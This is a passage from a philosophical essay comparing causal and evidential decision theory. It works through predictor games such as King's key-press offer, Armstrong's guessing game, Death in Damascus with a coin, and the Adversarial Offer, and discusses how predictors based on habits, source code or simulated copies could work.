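In *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Isaac King offered to play a similar game for real money. The player pays $10 per round to choose option A or B by pressing a key. Before each choice, a program predicts it from the player's earlier key presses and assigns $20.50 to the other option. The game has 100 rounds, and the player has half a second to make each choice.

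King argued that anyone who believes in CDT should accept. A player who considers A and B equally likely to carry the money values a round at 0.5 × $20.50 − $10, or $0.25, which comes to $25 over 100 rounds. But King makes a profit if the program is right more than about 51.2% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, the player's average result is much worse:

average result per round at 70% accuracy = 0.3 × $20.50 − $10 = −$3.85

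Over 100 rounds she loses $385 on average.

One commenter replied that CDT recommends declining the offer. The player decides whether to enter before the program makes any predictions, so she can consult the evidence about how predictable she is and stay out if she expects to lose. The commenter is right about the recommendation. King's figure of $0.25 is the value of a key press when the player is choosing which key to press. To decide whether to enter, she has to forecast her key presses, and CDT values entering at −$385 if the program is 70% accurate.

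However, this reply depends on the player's decision to enter being separate from the choices that the program predicts, not on the order of events. In the Opt-Out case, for example, the seller has already made her prediction when the buyer decides to avoid the sale.

King could remove this separation by selling the rounds one at a time. In each round, after the program has made its prediction, the player would press A, press B or keep her $10. She would then pay and choose in a single act, and the better key would always look worth at least $0.25. Skipping a round would not spare her the later ones, so foreseeing them would give her no reason to skip. If we ignore any effect of her key presses on later predictions, she would pay in all 100 rounds and lose $385 on average. Before the series began, she would have paid almost that much to avoid it.

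A commenter who favored CDT accepted King's original offer, but the discussion doesn't include a result. Accepting need not be a mistake under either theory. Another commenter claimed to keep such a program's accuracy between 30% and 40%. At 40% accuracy, the player gains $2.30 per round on average, so both theories recommend entering.

### Later rounds in the guessing game

In the guessing game, the player decides in each round whether to guess, and a guess that matches also leads to another round. The one-round calculation leaves out what that further round is worth. Let *V*, the continuation value, be what she expects to gain or lose in all later rounds if the game goes on. The calculations below come from the rules of the game and not from a published analysis. A match now brings −1 + *V*:

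causal value of "zero" = *q* × (−1 + *V*) + (1 − *q*) × 3

causal value of "one" = *q* × 3 + (1 − *q*) × (−1 + *V*)

At *q* = 1/2, each guess is worth 1 + *V*/2. She guesses if *V* is above −2, leaves if it is below −2, and is indifferent at −2.

Under CDT, she forecasts her later guesses as an outside observer would, because they are future choices. Against a perfect predictor, each later guess lowers *V* by 1. She is therefore certain in advance that she would lose a later guess, but when she comes to make it, she thinks she has an even chance of winning.

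Suppose the game stops after 100 rounds if she has neither won nor left. She can work backwards from the last round. We assume that *q* is 1/2 in every round, that she knows this, and that she leaves when guessing and leaving are tied.

| Round | *V* | Causal value of a guess | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | guesses |
| 99 | −1 | 0.5 | guesses |
| 98 | −2 | 0 | leaves |
| 97 | 0 | 1 | guesses |
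| 96 | −1 | 0.5 | guesses |
| 95 | −2 | 0 | leaves |

In round 100 no later rounds remain, so she would guess. In round 99 she foresees one loss, but guessing still looks worth 0.5. In round 98 she foresees two losses and would leave. Since she would leave in round 98, she foresees no later losses in round 97, and the pattern starts again. It repeats every three rounds back to the beginning, so she guesses in round 1, loses 1, and leaves in round 2.

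That result depends on details that seem unimportant. She would leave a 99-round game immediately but guess twice in a 101-round game. If she guesses when the options are tied, the pattern repeats every four rounds and she leaves the 100-round game immediately.

A player who ignores later rounds sets *V* to 0 in every round. She values each guess at 1, guesses in all 100 rounds and loses 100. Armstrong's calculation describes this player, who never leaves if the game has no last round. Foresight changes what CDT recommends because a player can now lose more than 1 by guessing. Leaving can even be ratifiable if *q* is 1/2 and the player expects that she would otherwise lose more than 2 in later rounds.

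### The endless game

Because the game has no last round, she cannot work backwards from one. If she forecasts that she will guess in every later round, her expected losses have no limit and she should leave now. But if she expects to reason the same way next round, she should forecast that she will leave then. That makes *V* 0, so she should guess now.

She can avoid this conflict by forecasting that she might do either. Suppose she has the same chance *g* of guessing in every round that she reaches. An outside observer would calculate:

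*V* = *g* × (−1 + *V*), so *V* = −*g*/(1 − *g*)

She is indifferent between guessing and leaving when *V* is −2, which requires *g* = 2/3. No other constant value of *g* makes her forecast of her own choices consistent with her reasoning. She loses 2 units on average, and the chance that she makes ten or more guesses is about 1.7%. So she eventually leaves, but on average she does worse than a follower of EDT, who never guesses.

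Under CDT, her forecasts can vary by round instead of keeping the steady chance of 2/3, because she may either guess or leave when she is indifferent. For example, she might expect to leave in rounds 3, 6, 9 and so on. She would then guess twice and leave in round 3, where she foresees two further losses and is exactly indifferent. A schedule starting with round 1 would work equally well, and she would then leave immediately.

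The predictor can increase her losses by promising a larger prize. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 1, a guess at *q* = 1/2 is worth 4.5 + *V*/2, so she is willing to guess as long as she foresees losses of no more than 9. The steady chance of guessing rises to 90% and her average loss rises to 9.

### A predictor that sometimes errs

Now suppose that the predictor matches each guess with the same probability *a*, independently of earlier rounds, and that the player knows *a*. If she always guesses, the game continues until she wins:

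*V* = *a* × (−1 + *V*) + (1 − *a*) × 3, so *V* = (3 − 4*a*)/(1 − *a*)

This is 0 at 75% accuracy and −2 at 83.3%. The table gives *V* for a player who always guesses and the steady chance of guessing that fits her reasoning at *q* = 1/2.

| Accuracy | *V* if she always guesses | Steady chance of guessing | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 80% | −1 | 100% | −1 |
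| 90% | −6 | 83% | −2 |
| 95% | −16 | 74% | −2 |
| 100% | no limit | 67% | −2 |

At accuracies between 75% and 83.3%, the player keeps guessing although she forecasts a loss, while a follower of EDT would leave. At 80% accuracy, for example, she needs five rounds on average to win, so she loses four times and then wins 3, for an average total of −1. With *V* at −1, each guess still looks worth 0.5 to her. Her forecast and her choice don't conflict, because *V* stays above −2 even if she expects to guess in every later round, and guessing therefore always ranks above leaving.

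When the predictor's accuracy *a* is above 83.3%, a player who expected to guess forever would leave. She is indifferent if her chance of guessing is 2/(6*a* − 3) in every round. Indifference requires *V* to equal −2, so her average loss stays at 2 as the accuracy rises to 100%.

### Uneven credences

All of these results assume that *q* is 1/2 in every round, as it is for a player who reaches deliberative equilibrium. They also assume that she expects to follow CDT later, cannot bind herself, and already knows the predictor's accuracy, so a match teaches her nothing. The assumption about *q* has the largest effect. Let *m* be her credence that the guess with the higher causal value will match the prediction. That guess is worth 3 − *m* × (4 − *V*), so she plays if *V* is above 4 − 3/*m*:

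| Credence that the better guess will match | She plays if *V* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2 |
| 0.25 | −8 |
| 0.10 | −26 |

Suppose she begins every round 90% confident of the prediction, guesses the opposite, and knows she will do the same in later rounds. Against a perfect predictor, she leaves only when she foresees 26 further losses. If she leaves whenever guessing and leaving are tied, working backwards through the 100-round game shows that she guesses 19 times before leaving. If her credence in a match is below about 3% in every round, she guesses in all 100 rounds, because she values even her first guess above 0 when she foresees 99 losses after it.

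## Letting chance choose

A player can choose her guess by tossing a coin. Game theorists recommend randomizing in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each move at random with equal probability cannot lose on average. In the guessing game, tossing a coin helps only if the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land. Even then, CDT gives the player no reason to prefer the coin to a guess of her own.

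### What the predictor knows about the coin

Suppose the player tosses a fair coin in every round, says "zero" for heads and "one" for tails, and continues until she wins.

If the predictor foresees how the coin will land, it writes down the right word every time. The player loses 1 per round and never wins, just as if she had chosen the words herself. Armstrong's rules describe this kind of predictor, which foresees the player's guess however she arrives at it.

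If the predictor foresees only that she will toss, it still has to write "zero" or "one", and the coin matches either word half the time:

value of one round = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1

Let *W* be what she can expect from the whole game. A match costs her 1 and puts her back where she started, so:

*W* = 0.5 × (−1 + *W*) + 0.5 × 3, so *W* = 2

She eventually wins 3, and on average she loses once before that. She finishes below 0 only if she loses the first four tosses, which happens one time in 16.

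A predictor might also penalise tossing. Suppose that when it foresees a toss, it writes a special mark that counts as a match for both words. The player then loses 1 in every round, even though the predictor does not know how the coin will land. With a milder penalty, a fine of *f* per toss, the whole game is worth 2 − 2*f*, so tossing is still better than leaving if *f* is below 1.

| What the predictor does | One round | Tossing until she wins |
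|---|---|---|
| Foresees how the coin lands | −1 | Loses without limit |
| Foresees only that she will toss | +1 | +2 |
| Makes both words lose when it foresees a toss | −1 | Loses without limit |

The coin does not have to be exactly fair. If it lands heads 60% of the time and the predictor knows this, the predictor writes "zero" in every round and is right 60% of the time. Each round is then worth 0.6, and the whole game is worth 1.5. The advantage disappears when the coin lands on one side 75% of the time.

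If the player guesses by tossing a fair coin that the predictor can't foresee, the predictor's accuracy *a* on those guesses falls to 1/2. Anyone who advises her to toss the coin can therefore assume a perfect predictor (*a* = 1) only for the guesses she makes without one.

### Why CDT will not pay for the coin

Assume that the predictor foresees the toss but not the result. The coin then lands independently of the prediction, and the player values tossing by averaging the causal values of the two guesses:

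causal value of tossing = 0.5 × (3 − 4*q*) + 0.5 × (4*q* − 1) = 1

Tossing a coin is worth the average of what the two guesses are worth, weighted if the coin is biased, so it can't be worth more than the better guess. If she is 80% confident that the prediction is "zero", saying "one" is worth 2.2 and tossing a fair coin is worth only 1. At *q* = 1/2, both guesses and the toss are worth 1. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out for their buyer, a follower of CDT never strictly prefers the coin, and considers it only when she is indifferent between the alternatives.

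She therefore refuses to pay anything for the coin, even 0.01. An onlooker who knows how well the predictor foresees the words she chooses herself expects her to lose 1 if she chooses a word and to gain 1 on average if she tosses the coin, an improvement of 2 units in a single round.

EDT values the toss at 1, a chosen guess at −1 and leaving at 0, so someone who follows it would pay up to 1 for a toss in a one-round game. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, found the same preference with a small computer model of Death in Damascus. Their program draws a merchant who always flees, always stays or always tosses a coin, each with probability 1/3. Death knows which kind of merchant he is and goes to the right city for the first two, but can only toss a coin of its own for the third. The program then finds that a follower of EDT would most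 like to learn that the merchant tosses.

### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed used CDT's indifference to chance to argue against the theory. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* restates the argument and defends CDT against it. Ahmed adds a merchant to the story of Death in Damascus, who offers, for a small fee, to toss a fair coin to decide which city the man goes to. Death may have foreseen whether the man accepts, but it cannot foresee how the coin will land.

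Let survival be worth 10, let the fee be Δ, and let *d* be the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus. Then:

causal value of Aleppo = 10*d*

causal value of Damascus = 10 × (1 − *d*)

causal value of the toss = 5 − Δ

The first two values add up to 10, so one of the cities is always worth at least 5. The toss is worth less than that, however small the fee, so CDT tells the man to refuse the merchant's offer. But if he chooses a city himself, he will almost certainly die, while the coin would save him half the time. Ahmed concludes that accepting the offer is the only rational choice, and that CDT is therefore false.

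Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar offer with larger stakes. Survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and a truly random coin costs $1. Because fleeing costs money, the man reaches deliberative equilibrium when his credence is 50.05% that he will stay and 49.95% that he will flee. If staying and dying counts as zero, each city then has a causal value of $499,500. A free coin toss would have the same value, so a toss that costs $1 is worth $499,499. He declines the coin to save a dollar, although he knows that Death perfectly predicts the choices he makes without the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational".

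Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a man who decides using a pseudorandom source, a procedure whose output he can't predict but Death can. They argue that he treats its output as unrelated to Death's location, and so values it as highly as the real coin. He therefore won't pay $1 to swap the pseudorandom source, which is certain to get him killed, for the coin, which would save him half the time.

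A more careful follower of CDT could avoid part of this mistake. Consulting the source doesn't affect what its output would be, so he can include that output when he describes the states. If he is certain that he will obey it, Death's city and the output match in every state he considers possible, so obeying it always means death. He would then stop using the source. But he still wouldn't buy the coin, because simply naming a city would still seem to give him an even chance of survival.

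### Lu's defence

Lu accepts the calculation but denies that the man ought to buy the coin. Part of the defence is that the man can randomise for free. William Harper held that a man who deliberates to equilibrium becomes a chance device that selects each city with probability 1/2, and that CDT permits only this mixture. Joyce allows the man either to pick a city or to randomise. If Harper is right, the man does not need the merchant, and he could also toss a penny of his own.

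This is a good reason to refuse to pay when a free device works equally well. Harper assumed that it does. In his treatment, Death can predict which mixture the man adopts but not the outcome of a chance device, internal or external. In Ahmed's example, however, the man's only unpredictable device is the merchant's coin, and by the calculation above, he should still refuse to pay for it.

Lu doubts that Death could foresee what the man does once he reaches equilibrium. If Death relies on statistics about the man's past behavior, they may be of little use in a situation the man has never been in. If Death simulates the man's reasoning, the simulation reaches the equilibrium and stops there, since the man's final act seems random even to him. Lu concludes that we have no coherent account of a Death who can predict the man's choice but not the coin.

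The argument about simulation is too quick. If the man habitually breaks ties alphabetically, a simulation that includes this habit can predict his choice more precisely than the equilibrium alone allows, without revealing anything about a coin outside his head. So Ahmed's combination of abilities is at least coherent, although Lu is right that the example doesn't explain it.

Lu also gives two football examples to explain why people want to accept the merchant's offer. In both, you take a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties, and you have a gadget that randomizes the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar. In one example, the goalkeeper studies your movements and face until you kick. Using the gadget at the last moment makes his observations useless, so CDT recommends it. In the other, he decides which way to dive when you step onto the pitch and then closes his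 eyes. Lu thinks you should not use the gadget here, because it can't affect a decision he has already made. On this account, people favor the merchant's coin because they imagine the observant goalkeeper, though Death is like the one with closed eyes.

The distinction is correct, and it shows that a follower of CDT would want to randomise when doing so prevents an accurate prediction. The second example less clearly supports refusing the gadget. If the goalkeeper cannot foresee the gadget's effect, people who use it score half the time, while people who choose a side themselves score 1% of the time. A critic of CDT will say that this difference is worth a scar. Lu will reply that the gadget does not cause the difference, and they will again disagree about whether to choose by causal values.

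Lu concedes that a follower of CDT will do badly if the example is coherent and the man has no free way to randomise. Lu blames the situation, and compares it to meeting a demon who punishes people for deliberating as CDT recommends. That comparison doesn't fit the guessing game well, because the predictor responds to the player's guess, not to the theory behind it. A player who follows CDT can toss the same coin as anyone else. She could expect to win 2 by tossing it until she wins, or she could leave without losing anything.

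### Requiring a ratifiable mixture

When a player is indifferent, CDT permits her to toss a coin but doesn't require it. Some defenders of CDT also require her choice to be ratifiable, and count "toss a coin" among her options.

Suppose the player in the guessing game is certain that she will toss a fair coin, and so considers the two predictions equally likely. Each guess is then worth 1, the toss is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0. No option is better than tossing, so tossing is ratifiable, while choosing "zero", choosing "one" and leaving are not. Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar result in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, the only ratifiable option is to buy each box with probability 1/2. Whichever box the seller guesses, the buyer then gets the $3 half the time, and gains $0.50 on average instead of losing $0.25.

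This result depends on what the player believes the predictor does when it foresees a toss. Suppose she knows that it always writes "zero" in that case. Once she is certain that she will toss, she is also certain that the prediction is "zero", so she expects to win 3 by saying "one". The toss is then no longer ratifiable, even though it would still win her 1 per round on average.

Without the added requirement, the player's reason for tossing also depends on the two boxes being exactly tied in value. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that B1 always contains an extra cent. A buyer who thinks the seller equally likely to have predicted either box now values B1 at $0.51, B2 at $0.50 and the toss at $0.505. If he acts on these values, he buys B1. A seller who foresaw this has put the $3 in B2, so the buyer pays $1 for a cent.

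If he deliberates first, his growing confidence that he will buy B1 makes it look less attractive, and the tie can return at slightly different credences. Let *x* be his credence that the seller predicted B1. The boxes are equally good when:

3 × (1 − *x*) + 0.01 = 3*x*, so *x* = 0.5017

The ratifiable mixture is therefore to buy B1 about 50.17% of the time, provided that the seller predicts each box as often as the buyer's device selects it. If she instead always predicts the likelier box, she will predict B1, so B2 will be certain to hold the $3 and the buyer will prefer it. In practice, a fair coin would still earn him about half a dollar against either seller, but a strict ratifiability requirement rules it out because it only brings the boxes close to a tie.

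### A seller who predicts randomising

Even if the seller can't predict how a coin will land, she may be able to predict that the buyer will flip one. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise. She earns $1 whenever he randomises and then buys a box.

CDT does not always recommend buying from her. Let *r* be the buyer's credence that she predicted randomising, and suppose he divides the rest equally between the predictions "B1" and "B2". Then:

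causal value of either box = 3 × (1 − *r*)/2 − 1

This is $0.50 when *r* is 0, nothing when *r* is 1/3 and −$0.85 when *r* is 0.9. However he divides the remaining probability, some box looks worth buying if *r* is below 1/3, and he declines if *r* is above 2/3. The original argument for buying assumed that he knew at least one box was full, so the threat of empty boxes can protect him.

The ratifiability requirement doesn't help the buyer here, because none of his four options is ratifiable. If he is certain that he will randomise, he expects both boxes to be empty and would rather decline. The other three options are still unratifiable, as in the original offer. Bell and colleagues' proof that a ratifiable policy exists does not apply, because it assumes that rewards vary continuously with the policy. Here they do not, since the seller puts $3 in B2 if she expects the buyer to take B1 for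 certain, but nothing if she expects him to use a device that selects B1 99.9% of the time.

He may still have a deliberative equilibrium. If the seller never errs, one equilibrium is a credence of 2/3 that he will toss and 1/3 that he will decline. Each box then has a one in three chance of holding $3, so buying, tossing and declining all have an expected value of zero. CDT therefore permits him to decline.

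The special mark in the guessing game has a similar effect. If the player's credence that the predictor wrote it is *r*, the better guess is worth at least 1 − 2*r* and at most 3 − 4*r*. She guesses if *r* is below 1/2 and leaves if it is above 3/4. A follower of CDT who suspects that the predictor expected her to toss can therefore have a causal reason to leave, even in a single round. Leaving is also ratifiable if she would still think the special mark sufficiently likely when certain that she will leave.

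### A seller who watches for the coin

Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out this option with a seller who fills the boxes according to her prediction of which one the buyer will buy, then watches how he chooses. She removes the money if she sees him toss a coin, or perhaps if she detects the brain activity of somebody reciting a counting rhyme to decide. Randomising now causes the boxes to be empty, so if he is sure to be detected, buying at random has a causal value of −$1. Declining is better, so no follower of CDT randomises.

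The buyer then faces the original offer again, so if he follows CDT, he buys a box and loses money on average. No option is ratifiable, because randomising is worse than declining and the other three options fail for the same reasons as before.

The seller does not need to notice every toss. Suppose she notices with probability *s*, and the buyer thinks both boxes equally likely to be full before she acts. Then:

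causal value of tossing = (1 − *s*) × $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 − $1.50 × *s*

Either box still seems to be worth $0.50 without the coin, so any chance of detection makes tossing seem worse than choosing directly. CDT therefore recommends that the buyer choose a box himself, even though at *s* = 0.1 this would lose him $0.25 on average, while tossing would earn him $0.35.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also outline a scheme without any such observation. The seller again leaves the boxes empty if she predicts randomising, but she offers a larger prize to a buyer who thinks they are probably empty. If his *r* is 0.9, he gives each box a 5% chance of being full, so a prize above $20 makes a box seem worth more than its price. With a prize of $21, the seller profits only if the box he buys is full less than about 4.8% of the time, so she needs to be a much better predictor than in the original offer. A perfect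 predictor in the guessing game doesn't have this problem, because it never pays the prize.

Once a buyer has a chance device, the probabilities with which he buys each box are part of his behavior, and choosing them is part of his decision. This weakens an objection that a defender of CDT may raise, that it is unfair to penalize somebody for tossing a coin. The objection would be stronger if the seller punished a private feature of the buyer's reasoning that didn't affect what he did. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why detecting a toss should be less realistic than predicting a choice made without one.

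The defender could also insist that the buyer be able to hide whether he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well declare Newcomb-type problems impossible or irrelevant. Hiding it would also be hard for a buyer whose deliberate choices are predictable. If he let a second coin decide whether to use the first, the seller could still foresee his decision to toss the second.

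## How the predictor could work, and whether it can be perfect

A defender of CDT may doubt that anyone could predict the player well enough for the game to take place. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that this would be the most convincing defence of the theory if someone could establish it. Its success depends on how the predictor works. Existing programs look for habits in people's guesses, but they make mistakes. A predictor that ran an exact copy of the player would make none, but then the player might have to ask whether she is the copy.

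### Patterns in past guesses

Most people are bad at behaving randomly, and a short program can exploit this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes one in *Quantum Computing since Democritus* (2013), and people now call such programs Aaronson oracles. A player repeatedly presses one of two keys and tries to be unpredictable. A typical version of the program takes her last five keypresses, which can form 32 sequences, and counts what she pressed next each time the same sequence came up before. If she has followed "zero, one, zero, one, zero" with "one" nine times and "zero" three times, it predicts "one". Aaronson reports that his program was right between 70% and 80% of the time with his students, except for one whom it predicted correctly only half the time and who said that he had just used his free will. Aaronson also reports that he couldn't beat the program himself, although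 he knew how it worked.

Rock-paper-scissors programs work in a similar way. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. This means it won about 62% of the rounds that were not ties. If a third of all rounds were ties, it won about 41% of all rounds, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Aaronson's accuracy figures fall on both sides of 75%, the point at which guessing stops being profitable in Armstrong's game. A program that counts keypresses would have little chance to learn during the game, which ends at the first wrong prediction, so it would need a record of the player's habits from somewhere else, such as practice rounds. Nobody has shown that such a program can produce the endless losses that Armstrong describes, but with suitable stakes it can make a follower of CDT accept bets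 that lose on average.

Even this works only if the player cannot keep the same counts. If she can, she knows what the program will predict, says the opposite and wins 3. King's offer of a hundred rounds gave the player half a second for each choice, which left no time for counting.

A predictor can also rely on what other people have done. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes how someone with enough money and few scruples could stage Newcomb's problem this way. The predictor sorts people into categories, finds out how often people in each category take one box, and predicts accordingly. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, what they have read and perhaps how they approach such a choice. A predictor with access to church lists or library records might be right 80% of the time without understanding how anyone there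 thinks.

The player must not know too much about how people like her choose. In a story Neal discusses, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. A philosophy student who knows that such students nearly always take both boxes can infer, before she chooses, that the opaque box is empty. Neal therefore requires that nothing the player knows, including the course of her own deliberation, change the probability that the prediction is right, given the choice she makes. In the guessing game, a player who knew that people like her usually say "one" would break this condition. She would say "zero", and the predictor's good record with other people would not help it predict her choice.

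Neal argues that taking both boxes is right when the predictor uses categories. The link between a player's choice and the prediction might be her religion, her genes or a book she once read. She does better by taking both boxes under each of these explanations, so she doesn't need to know which is true. In the guessing game she would need to know, because some explanations would favour "zero" and others "one". Someone can therefore accept Neal's whole case for taking both boxes without having an argument for guessing.

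### Reading the source code

If the player is a deterministic computer program, the predictor needs only her code and her input to find out what she will say, because such a program always gives the same output for the same input. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to argue against the claim that a true follower of CDT is always unpredictable. That claim implies that no deterministic program can follow CDT, whatever calculations it performs, and Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory. They add that one could in principle make an atom-by-atom copy of any physical agent that chooses deterministically, and use the copy to predict the agent's choices.

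The predictor needs to know the program's input as well as its code. Neal notes that a predictor could easily duplicate an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer, because such computers are designed to allow copying. If the original receives no video or other outside signals, the predictor can put the duplicate in an identical artificial environment, run it on a faster computer and get a perfect prediction before the original starts deliberating. If the program reads a clock or uses physical noise, the duplicate may receive a different input and give a different answer.

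This is the simplest way to meet Armstrong's assumptions. The player who breaks ties alphabetically could be a program of this kind. If it considers only the current round and settles at *q* = 1/2 each time, it always says "one" and loses 1 in every round to a predictor that has read its instructions. If a program instead kept reversing its conclusion forever, running a duplicate would produce no prediction, and the program itself would never guess.

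Neal sets this case aside on the grounds that Newcomb's problem is about how people should decide, and that the right choice for a program may differ. That limit is reasonable for a paper about people, but it doesn't help someone who defends CDT as a theory of rational choice for any agent.

The predictor can work out the alphabetical program's answer by reading its code, without running it. For a longer program, running a duplicate may be the only practical method, and the player then has to consider that it might be the duplicate.

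### A player who may be the copy

Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation could predict human beings almost perfectly. Someone's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and sorting people into categories would miss such details. The simulation would have to include her brain and the room around her, which is far beyond present technology. According to quantum physics, nobody can copy a physical state exactly without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation is impossible even in principle. A good enough simulation might still be possible if choices depend only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether they do. Neal suspects that close copies of some people would still quite often choose differently from the originals.

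Suppose the predictor can run such a copy. On a functionalist view of the mind, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the copy is conscious and its thoughts feel just like the player's. The player then can't tell which of the two she is. If she is the copy, her choice causes the prediction, so CDT must take that effect into account. In Newcomb's problem, the copy gains the real player $1,000,000 by taking one box, while the real player loses $1,000 by doing so. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either:

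causal advantage of taking one box = 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT now gives the same advice as EDT. The argument requires the copy to care about the real player's winnings, since the predictor will presumably switch the copy off before anyone opens a box. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care about someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially as the copy is never sure it isn't that person. If the copy did not care, only the chance of being the real player would matter, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

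In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how far this argument extends. They ask when CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about where the agent might be, permits her to follow the policy she would have liked to adopt in advance. A policy is a set of probabilities for her acts, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected result given that she follows it.

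Their usual rule for these beliefs, Generalised Thirding, makes her credence in each position proportional to the number of times she should expect somebody with her thoughts to occupy it. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails, it runs a copy of the player and follows the copy's choice, so it is right 75% of the time. The three possible positions are the real player after heads, the real player after tails, and the copy after tails. They are equally likely, so her credence that she is the copy is 1/3. Taking one box then has a causal advantage of 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

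Other predictors may respond to the player in more complicated ways than by running a literal copy of her. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the predictor's behaviour is a differentiable function of the probabilities in the player's policy, she can have beliefs under which CDT permits the policy that is best in advance. Her credence that she is in each position then reflects how strongly small changes in her policy affect what happens there. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might reasonably identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, including a prediction.

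CDT may also permit worse policies. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, it permits a twin to never cooperate, to cooperate about 36% of the time, or to cooperate about 88% of the time. Cooperating about 88% of the time is the best of all her policies, and about 36% is the worst.

The theorem has two main conditions. The dependence must not change abruptly, as it does when a seller empties both boxes at the slightest sign of randomising. The copy and the player must also randomise independently, so that one may say "zero" while the other says "one". A perfect predictor in the guessing game violates this second condition. Cooper and colleagues show that their results can fail if either condition is dropped.

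### Whether a possible copy should guess

Suppose that in one round of the guessing game, the predictor runs one copy of the player and writes down the copy's word. If the copy leaves, the predictor tosses a coin to decide which word to write. The player has credence *c* that she is the copy, and she cares only about what the real player gets.

If she is the real player, one word is worth 3, the other −1, and leaving 0. On average, the two words are worth 1 more than leaving.

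If she is the copy, the result depends on what the real player will do. Should the real player guess, the copy's word will either match that guess, for −1, or differ from it, for 3. The two words are again worth 1 on average, but so is leaving, because the predictor's coin then chooses the word. Should the real player leave, nothing the copy does makes any difference. Either way, the average for the two words is the same as the value of leaving. Putting the two possibilities together:

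average value of the two words − value of leaving = (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × 0 = 1 − *c*

At least one word is therefore a better choice than leaving, by 1 − *c* or more. At *c* = 1/2 the advantage is at least 0.5, and it disappears only if she is certain she is the copy. Under CDT, she should still guess.

The result differs from Newcomb's problem, where the copy helps the real player by taking one box whatever the real player does, because the copy in this game helps by saying a different word from the real player. When the player considers being the copy, she holds the real player's word fixed, just as she held the prediction fixed before, so she still thinks the two words might differ.

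They might differ if each can toss her own coin. In that case the best policy to choose in advance is to guess by tossing a fair coin, which earns 1 on average. CDT permits this, as the theorem requires, because neither word looks better when both are equally likely.

The theorem also holds in a less obvious variant. Suppose the predictor writes "leave" whenever the copy leaves, so that any guess by the real player then wins 3. Let both of them guess with probability *g* and choose their words with separate fair coins:

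real player's average result = *g* × (3 − 2*g*)

This reaches its maximum of 1.125 at *g* = 3/4. For a player with *c* = 1/2, the causal advantage of guessing over leaving is 1.5 − 2*g*, which is 0 at *g* = 3/4. So CDT permits her to guess three quarters of the time, which is also the best policy to choose in advance.

However, a predictor whose copy tosses a separate coin is right only half the time. For the predictor to be perfect, the copy must always say the same word as the player. Every guess then loses 1, so the best policy to choose in advance is to leave. Under the original rule, where a coin toss decides the word if the copy leaves, a player who is sure that both of them will leave still values a guess at 1 − *c*, so she would rather guess than leave unless she is certain that she is the copy.

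The same thing happens in the Adversarial Offer if the seller runs a perfect copy of the buyer. If the buyer is sure that both he and the copy will decline, he expects both boxes to be full. If he is the real buyer, he would gain $2 by buying one. If he is the copy, buying would change nothing, because the real buyer is going to decline. His expected gain from buying is 2 × (1 − *c*) dollars, so he prefers to buy. Uncertainty about being the copy makes CDT agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem, but they still disagree about both of these cases.

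### A player who computes the prediction

Some people object that a perfect predictor is logically impossible. Suppose that the predictor is a computer program and the player has a copy of it. She runs it on a description of herself, then says "one" if it predicts "zero" and "zero" if it predicts "one". The program either predicts her answer wrongly or never produces a prediction, so no program can correctly predict every player that is able to run it.

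Neal describes a similar difficulty in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Someone who takes both boxes when she sees the million, and only one when she doesn't, makes every prediction false. The prediction causally affects her choice here, as it does for the player who runs the predictor.

A follower of CDT who learned the prediction would say the opposite. If she learns that it is "zero", she values saying "one" at 3 and says it. Joyce requires her to use all freely available evidence, which even includes running the predictor if she can do so freely. A follower of EDT who knew the prediction would also say the opposite. A predictor can therefore be perfect only against players who can't find out what it has written, whichever theory they follow.

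The argument assumes that the player has enough computing power, that she has access to the predictor's method and data, and that the predictor must be right about everyone. The game is possible if any of these assumptions is false.

Computing power is the most natural one to give up. Suppose the player must answer within a million steps of computation. A predictor can always find her answer by simulating her for up to a million steps. Including its own work, this takes more than a million steps, so she can't finish simulating the predictor before she has to answer. If she tries, the predictor's copy of her also runs out of time, and the predictor still learns what she does when her time is up. It can therefore perfectly predict every deterministic player with this time limit. The faster computer in Neal's example of the duplicated program gives the predictor the same advantage.

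Secrecy also prevents a player from predicting the predictor, because a player who knows how an Aaronson oracle counts but can't see its record of her keypresses can't compute its next prediction. The third assumption is stronger than the guessing game needs, since Armstrong's predictor only has to be right about the player it faces. It could refuse to play against anyone able to run it. The objection therefore limits which players the predictor can face, but it doesn't show that the game is impossible.

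### Whether anyone could stage the game

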